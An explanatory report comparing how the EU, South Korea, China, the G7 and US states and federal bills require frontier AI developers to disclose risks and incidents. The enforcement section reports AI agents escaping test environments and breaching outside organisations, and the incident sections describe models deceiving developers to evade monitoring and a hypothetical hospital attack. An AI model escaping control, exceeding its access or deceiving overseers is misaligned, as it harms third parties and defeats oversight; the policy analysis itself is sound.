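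Downstream companies should receive the form fields meant for them without having to ask. They can also request further information they need, which they should normally receive within 14 days. The AI Office receives information only on request, and it must state the legal basis and purpose and ask only for the fields it strictly needs. Government officials may therefore never read a completed form. The chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the contents but does not require it.

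Under the safety and security chapter, companies must give the AI Office much more information, without waiting for a request. The first document is a safety framework, similar in purpose to the one California requires. In it, the company defines levels of risk, decides which are acceptable, explains what it will do when a model approaches an unacceptable one, and estimates when its models might reach one. The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it.

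The Code is more prescriptive than California's statute about which risks the framework must address. Signatories always have to consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

They must also look for others. California doesn't include manipulation among its routes to catastrophe.

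The second document is the Model Report, which the AI Office should normally have by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the company must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin remains, and what could invalidate this reasoning. The company must also describe its evaluations and mitigations and include random samples of prompts and the model's responses. The chapter has separate rules on when a company needs outside evaluators.

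These contents make the Model Report a much better basis for judging a model than the four summaries in a Californian transparency report. For example, an official with samples from a cyber test could see whether the model failed because the task was too hard or because someone had set up the test badly. Once the company has written down what would undermine its case, the Office can later ask whether that has happened.

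Signatories must publish summarised versions of their framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A company could reasonably argue that publication is rarely necessary because the AI Office already has the full text.

The US states chose almost the opposite arrangement, in which companies publish most disclosures and make a smaller set confidentially. Journalists and rival researchers can compare what companies publish, even if the responsible agency has no staff. The European arrangement gets more candid and detailed material, but it depends on the AI Office having enough capable people to read it. For companies that operate in both places, the two arrangements partly make up for each other, because people in Europe can also read a framework published for California. Developers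 that meet the EU's lower threshold but not the American one have no such duty to publish.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list now has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, and European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models, are not on the list.

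Meta announced that it would not sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong path on AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other "adequate means" that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta must do the same for all of its duties.

A company that refuses to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must still make the required disclosures; the main difference is how it proves that it has complied. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes this as more predictable and less work for them. A company that doesn't sign can design its own documents, but it can't be sure in advance that the Commission will accept them. Signing may lose some of its advantage once the EU publishes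 a harmonised technical standard, because a company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply.

### The summary of training data

The training-content summary is the only document that every provider must publish, including providers of open models. The AI Office issued a template for it in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form in three parts. The first part identifies the provider and the model and describes the data in broad terms, such as whether they are text or images. The second covers the data's sources, with separate sections for public datasets, private datasets, material collected from websites, users' data, and synthetic data generated by other AI models. In the third, the provider explains how it handled copyright owners' opt-outs and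 removed illegal content.

The most useful part of the EU template may be its list of websites. A provider that collected data online must name the sites from which it took the most, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The list must cover the top 10% of domains by volume of content taken, though small companies can give a shorter one. California's AB 2013 requires no such list. A large newspaper that finds its site on an EU list has some evidence to support a licence negotiation or a lawsuit.

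The cut-off works badly for small publishers. If a developer took material from a million domains, it would name only 100,000 of them. A specialist blog would almost certainly be left out, so its owner couldn't tell from the summary whether the developer had used it. The list also identifies sites and not individual works, so a novelist whose book was copied onto a large file-sharing site couldn't tell whether the developer had used the book. The European Commission's stated aim is modest enough to fit these limits. Its *General FAQ* describes the summary as helping rightsholders assess what types of content a provider used and whether the provider respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining.

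The duty to publish a summary began to apply to new models in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce it until August 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2027. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for every published summary and found only five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the duty began. This suggests that a legal duty without a penalty did not persuade the largest companies to publish. Some may have treated their updates as versions of an older model and relied on the later deadline, but that is unlikely to explain all the missing summaries.

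The same researchers built a checklist of 242 measures for judging summaries, because the Commission had not told readers how to judge them. The measures cover whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and whether people can find it and understand it well enough to act on it. Readers can use the checklist to spot an empty field or a vague answer, but not a dataset that the provider left out. The public also has no access to the fuller account of the data that the AI Office can request.

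### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in the worked example, the maximum would be at least $18 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Another regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission gets access to a model for testing and chooses independent experts, and how a provider can defend itself before a fine. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the text.

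The Commission has so far used its powers mainly to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 companies received them. A Commission spokesman said the requests mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP story in The Star. Such a request comes before any formal investigation and doesn't mean that the Commission has found a violation.

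*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) adds that the Commission separately approached providers that had not published training-data summaries. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called the requests necessary but not enough to enforce the Act. That seems fair, because a company may well publish a missing summary when asked, but the Commission will have to do more if the summary is poor.

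In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during tests. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about these incidents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. If the report is right, the Office's new powers have already made some difference, because it no longer has to settle for what companies volunteer.

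Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, the Act would give a developer no duties to the AI Office under these rules until it released a dangerous model, even if the model broke into another company's computers during months of testing. The Commission, however, told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

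The Commission's reading is easier to defend for a model that a company later releases. Annex XI requires an account of how that model was trained and tested, and a provider can hardly assess its risks properly if it ignores what happened in the tests. The literal reading looks stronger for a model that the company never releases. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, notes that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market. California's law avoids much of this argument because a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training, and some of the law's duties explicitly cover internal use.

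Enforcement also has practical limits. Harshvardhan Pandit, one of the researchers who studied the training summaries, told Soares that a provider threatened with a restriction could say that it had fixed the problem, or that it had shut down the model and switched to another. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has enough legal powers but needs more political support, money and technical expertise. Even so, when asked about the OpenAI incidents in September, the Commission's spokesman said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

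The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes meant to simplify the rules, took effect on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes delays to the rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover particular uses of AI such as hiring. The delays do not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, and the Omnibus left the four duties in Article 53 unchanged.

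The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI changed who supervises some products. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising an AI system when the same company, or group of companies, made both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Office therefore oversees both ChatGPT and the OpenAI models that power it. If a hospital software firm builds a product on one of those models, the Office still supervises the model, but national authorities generally supervise the product. For the largest developers, this means the same regulator sees information about both a model and its most popular use.

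### South Korea, China and the G7

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the closest of the three schemes to the American frontier laws. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose training compute passes a threshold. The government's implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how much it could affect people. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, but Article 32 doesn't require it to publish them. The law deals separately with telling users that they are interacting with AI.

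The duty is binding, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and Article 43 doesn't directly penalize a failure to submit the results. The ministry would first have to order the company to correct the failure, and could then fine it for ignoring the order. The government has also said it will hold off on fines for at least the first year. Such a small fine gives large developers almost no reason to comply, but they would probably do so to stay on good terms with the ministry.

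China's rules depend on what a service does and who can use it, with no compute threshold. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (2023) requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes most public chatbots, which must do both before launch. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop generative AI but don't offer it to the public in mainland China. A model that a company uses only internally would therefore not need a filing, however capable it was.

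The assessment gives officials detailed evidence about a model's answers. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, asked providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and to get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Many of the risks it lists concern political content, discrimination and other unlawful or harmful speech. Article 19 also requires a provider under inspection to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its rules for labelling data and how its algorithm works. The public mostly learns that a service has completed its filing. The questions about data resemble European ones, but the system was designed mainly to control what models tell people, and it reveals less about dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

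The G7's scheme is voluntary. In 2023 the seven governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima Process. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Any organisation that develops advanced AI can answer a questionnaire about its practices, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website. The questions cover how the organisation evaluates and manages risk, secures its systems, reports on its models, governs itself, labels AI-generated content, funds safety research and serves wider social interests.

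| Scheme | Who discloses | What | To whom | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation, information for customers, training summary, and risk assessments for the upper tier | Mainly the AI Office and downstream companies | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of advanced systems above 10^26 operations | Results of risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT | Yes, with small fines |
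| China's Interim Measures | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Cyberspace authorities | Yes |
| G7 Hiroshima framework | Any developer of advanced AI that chooses to | Answers about its own practices | Public | No |

The Hiroshima answers describe an organisation as a whole, so they can't replace a report on a particular model. A company can describe a careful testing process without revealing that its latest release failed a test. It can also decline to take part, and the OECD can't fine it for doing so. However, a frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk in its Hiroshima report could be breaking the ban on false statements in California's SB 53.

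## What would the proposed US federal laws and the voluntary agreements add?

The United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks or transparency reports. The main bills in Congress would create one, with much larger fines than the states can impose and a power to stop a dangerous model. For now, the federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements with the companies.

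### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a transparency framework in July 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53. The proposal would cover only the largest developers, with suggested cut-offs such as annual revenue of about $100 million or annual spending on research or capital of about $1 billion. Each of these companies would have to publish a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks and, with each new model, a system card summarising its tests and safeguards. The company would also have to certify that it was following its framework, and lying about this would be illegal.

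Anthropic's proposal has much the same structure as SB 53, but its spending test would close the gap that SB 53 leaves for well-funded laboratories with few sales. CSIS notes that the proposal has no security measures, whereas SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models. The proposal also relies on each company to vouch for its own compliance.

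Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged Congress to require developers to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. He also called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "too blunt".

By October 2026, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress that would go beyond disclosure. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also displace some state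 AI laws.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market, if its narrow power replaced the broader ones that officials currently use. The FRONTIER Act, which Hashim considers much stronger, carries some of the same risk.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

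Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. They had released a much broader draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, seven weeks earlier. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the new bill as that draft's "frontier-oversight core".

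The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts developers into three tiers, each with its own duties and those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; confidential risk reports |
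| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that the top tier would cover roughly five companies.

The company in the earlier worked example, which earns $600 million in 2026 and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, easily passes the $50 million revenue test but may not pass the spending test. At the chip speed in the European Commission's example, the training run would take about 170 million chip-hours. If each chip-hour cost $2, the run would cost about $340 million, and the company would need another $660 million or so of AI spending within three years to count as large. If it spent less, it would not need a framework under the federal bill,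 although it would still need one in California.

A laboratory that spends billions but has almost no revenue would also be exempt from the framework requirement, because a large developer must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds. This gap is smaller than California's, though, since a company can reach $50 million in revenue over three years much more easily than $500 million in one.

The bill would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise all these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better training methods let companies build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

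### What developers would publish

Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework much like California's. The main addition is that the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law and review them every year. Federal rules could presumably prevent the vague promises that California allows, by making companies name their tests and the results that would trigger more safeguards.

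These rules would govern what goes into a framework, but the bill doesn't authorise the Under Secretary to write safety standards for the models themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees the bill's lack of detailed technical standards as an advantage. It prefers to let licensed IVOs judge whether each very large developer's framework is adequate, which seems sensible while experts still disagree about which tests to trust. But much of the bill's effect would then depend on assessors that the government hasn't yet licensed.

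The transparency report is close to the one in the state laws, with machine-readable risk summaries, as in Illinois. Even the smallest developers must report their assessments of catastrophic risk, but they may have none to report. The bill refers to assessments that a developer carries out under its framework, and small developers don't need a framework.

A company could delay its public report if it deployed a model under confidentiality obligations for security or national security reasons. It would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time it deployed the model, and publish the report once it released the model without those obligations. The delay could apply to a model that a company first gives only to an intelligence agency.

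The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements is weaker than California's. It covers only statements in the transparency report that the developer knows are inaccurate. If a chief executive exaggerated a model's safety in an interview, California could sue under SB 53, but the federal government could not use this ban.

### Fines and the public registry

The bill sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, the same as in California, but counts each day as a separate violation. If the company in the worked example released its model and withheld the transparency report for 90 days, it could owe up to $90 million, or 15% of its 2026 revenue. The three states together could fine it about $3 million for the same failure, if each treated it as a single violation. A federal fine could therefore exceed what a company of this size would gain by hiding a bad test result.

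The bill would also let the government fine small frontier developers that the state laws' penalty clauses don't cover. The US Attorney General could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the developers' confidential reports. A state's case would pause if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations.

Large developers would have to register every year with the Under Secretary, who would publish a list of them, much as in New York. A privately held company would have to name anyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. An unregistered large developer could not legally develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, and would owe $10,000 for each day it did, ten times New York's daily fine.

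### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". None of the three state laws grants this power. The Secretary could limit an order to certain users or uses, or let the model run only with specified safeguards.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger left no time for that, the order could come first. A case might then run as follows:

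1. On day 0, the company receives a provisional order, which takes effect at once.
2. By day 10, it applies for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. By day 40, the Secretary decides.
4. On day 45, the provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one.
5. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts.

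The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Before then, it could ask a court to block the provisional order only by claiming that the law itself was unconstitutional. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

An order would normally also apply to modified versions of the model and to new models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company could not escape the order by fine-tuning the model slightly and renaming it.

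The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which is vague. A model that could foreseeably help someone make a biological weapon arguably presents a risk today, even if nobody is trying to use it that way. A Secretary could read the definition more broadly than a company would, and the first case would probably depend on which reading prevails.

The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with sensitive details removed, but not a provisional order that lapses. The public might therefore never learn that the government had stopped a model for six weeks. Congress would receive a copy of either kind of order within three days.

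These orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the grounds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions. But if the Secretary did not want to act, or a court set the order aside, the rest of the federal government would have no other way to stop the model on those grounds.

### From disclosure to licensing

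Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's revision would no longer displace stronger state laws. Obernolte is not a sponsor, although Trahan has said they are still talking.

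The proposals range from disclosure alone to a licence for each model.

| Proposal | Who proposed it | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency framework, July 2025 | Anthropic | Disclosure |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, March 2026 | Reps. Jacobs, Beyer and Lawler | Disclosure |
| Senate disclosure bill | Sens. Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford | Disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act, July and November 2026 | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan; revision by Trahan | Disclosure, outside assessment and a power to block dangerous models |
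| SAFE AI Act, draft of December 2026 | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government testing and safety standards, with a power to block release |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Sen. Schiff | Approval before every release |

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would require developers to disclose how they build, train and deploy their models. Its sponsors complain that the public generally can't find out what data a model learned from or how its developer tested it, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026). That concern is closer to California's AB 2013 and the EU's training summary than to SB 53.

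The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government would therefore depend much less on what companies report, because an evaluator who had seen a model fail a test would know if the developer left that test out of its transparency report.

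In an outline published on 19 November, the sponsors promised safety frameworks, incident reporting, more transparency and civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft that followed would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If it had been law when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face might have been able to sue OpenAI.

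The draft would also let the government limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities, and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three bills, but they criticise its timetable. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in February 2027, those measures would begin in August 2028.

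The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff of California announced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), comes closest to a licensing system, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could release a model unless an official found a reason to stop it. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because a company that needs approval has to wait until the doubts are resolved. But the MONITOR Act isn't stricter in every respect, since it would have independent organisations test models, while the SAFE AI Act would use government staff.

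None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control the new Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues, and that may help the stricter versions. But a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Preemption

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has been the most disputed part of these bills. It could stop California, New York and Illinois from enforcing their transparency laws after Congress passed one of its own.

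In December 2025, President Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order, without waiting for Congress. In the order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome, including any that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. He asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

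An executive order cannot repeal a state law. SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks after the order, and Illinois enacted its own law the following July. Only Congress, an agency using powers Congress gave it, or a court could override these laws. The White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations in March 2026, but preemption divides legislators even in bills on other subjects. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes partisan disagreement over preemption in bills on children's online safety.

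The Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have suspended for three years any state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour also opposed the draft (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026).

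The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause with no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws such as those against fraud. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, even though the clause says "new". California's AB 2013 would probably survive, because most of its training data requirements are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

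This clause could leave gaps. It has no delayed start, so it would apparently take effect when the President signed the bill, but large developers would have another year to publish their federal frameworks. During that year, a company might not need a framework under any American law. The company in the worked example could permanently lose its duty to publish a framework if it had spent less than $1 billion on AI, because California could no longer require one and the federal bill wouldn't.

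It's also unclear whether a state could require frameworks from developers whose models fall just below 10^26 operations. The clause protects developers of all AI models, but the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models only. A court could decide that a state law on smaller models fell outside the clause, or that Congress meant to leave the whole subject to federal law.

One argument for a single national rule is practical. Developers release the same model across the country, and complying with fifty different sets of definitions, deadlines and forms would take up staff time without making the model safer. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte quotes Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the July bill, as wanting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Another argument is democratic, because if a developer changes how it tests models everywhere to satisfy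 New York, people in the other 49 states are affected by a rule that their representatives never voted on.

So far, however, the patchwork is a small problem because the three state laws are so alike. The problem could grow if New York's new office adds its own reporting rules or Michigan adopts its different test for coverage. Even then, the extra paperwork would be minor for a company that spends more than $1 billion on AI.

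The case for a federal minimum is that states can act sooner and correct weak federal rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations made this argument in a September letter to the Senate, asking Congress to set a strong minimum and not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Representative Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and her Republican cosponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, also wants to leave room for states' own safeguards.

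For transparency requirements, a federal minimum seems better than a single national rule. If two states require different documents, a company can usually publish both. The argument for a single rule is stronger for decisions about release, where one state might require a safeguard that another forbids, or where the evidence is classified.

Preemption also helps sponsors win votes for a federal law. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By December, all three main bills left stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable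 shift. Keeping those laws makes the bills better for transparency but perhaps harder to pass, since companies would gain less from them.

### Testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some models before their public release under agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to their major new models before and after release. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on AI that concerns testing before release.

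Early access gives officials information that a transparency report can't. They can test the model with their own questions, including classified ones about weapons, while the developer still has time to add safeguards. But participation is voluntary, and CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to assess models systematically, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. The budget is less than a twentieth of the estimated computing cost of the single training run in the worked example. The agreements also give the public no right to see the results.

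In practice, companies may find it hard to refuse the government. OpenAI planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone in summer 2026, but the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, recounts this episode and argues that it formalised a practice of government approval for frontier models. Third Way says the White House can also pressure developers through executive orders and export controls.

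This arrangement gives the government considerable influence without the safeguards of a statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to justify an emergency order, hold a hearing if the company asked for one, and eventually publish the order or let it lapse. Officials can make an informal request without doing any of this, so the public has to rely on the company or journalists to learn that officials intervened, and may never learn why.

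### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies reached a voluntary accord with the White House. On 3 December, the two sides agreed on deadlines for carrying it out. The White House's SI Force, a body that works on advanced AI, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. That is much sooner than any statute would require. Illinois doesn't require audits until 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would give developers a year after it became law.

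The drawback of this speed is that no law defines what these auditors must examine, how independent they must be or what they must publish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a small firm for a narrow review. The accord also covers only the companies that joined it, and another administration could drop it.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Up to $1 million per violation |
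| New York and Illinois laws | Mostly in force from 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts | Proposals | None |
| CAISI testing agreements | Voluntary | No set fine, though officials may apply other pressure |
| White House accord and its deadlines | Voluntary | No set fine, though officials may apply other pressure |

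State law can make some of these voluntary promises binding. SB 53 holds large developers to their own frameworks, so a company that promises an outside audit in its framework must keep that promise. California could also act if the company falsely claimed to have hired an auditor to reassure people about catastrophic risk. A company's commitment to audits is therefore firmer if its framework includes them.

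## What must developers tell governments in confidence?

Developers must give governments some information that they don't have to publish. California and New York require private reports of critical safety incidents and regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. California also protects some employees who take their concerns to the authorities. Confidentiality lets a company describe a weakness without revealing it to attackers, and probably makes the company more candid. But journalists and researchers can't spot omissions in reports they never see, so the usefulness of these reports depends heavily on what the laws require and who reads them.

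### Critical safety incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four events that a frontier developer must report:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
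- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require harm. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. New York's amended RAISE Act (*S. 8828*) uses the same definition.

The EU's Code of Practice uses the AI Act's broader term, "serious incident", which covers death, serious harm to people's health, serious harm to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The reporting deadline depends on what happened and ranges from 2 to 15 days, according to Charnock and colleagues.

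| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
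| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What is published later | Anonymised totals every year from 2027 | Anonymised totals every year from 2028, with any recommended changes to the law | Nothing required |

The two states' deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer's staff find logs suggesting that its model escaped their control, disabled a hospital's computers and injured a patient, and on 20 March they conclude that it did. If the logs were strong enough to support a reasonable belief, New York's 72 hours began on 1 March and the report was due on 4 March. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, but the statute doesn't define discovery. The company could argue that it discovered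 the incident only on 20 March, and report it on 4 April.

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, the rule applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses the danger. If thieves had copied a model's weights and seemed about to use them in an attack, but had not yet hurt anyone, the theft would not count as a critical safety incident. The 24-hour rule would therefore not require the developer to alert anyone, though the developer would presumably call the police anyway.

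The report can be very short. Both states ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer may send a fuller version later. The EU Code calls for much more follow-up. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

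California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers send, and may review those that members of the public submit through the same system. The office or the Attorney General can pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate" state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's office has broader discretion to send reports to other governmental entities. Journalists cannot obtain the reports through either state's public records law.

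The yearly reports will give the public only anonymised and aggregated information. California's first report may contain hardly any incidents, because few companies are frontier developers and the definition of an incident is narrow. Readers won't be able to tell whether a low number means the models behaved well or developers read the definition narrowly.

A future federal reporting rule could replace these duties, because both states let their offices accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to the federal authorities. California's statute has no such condition.

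### Near misses

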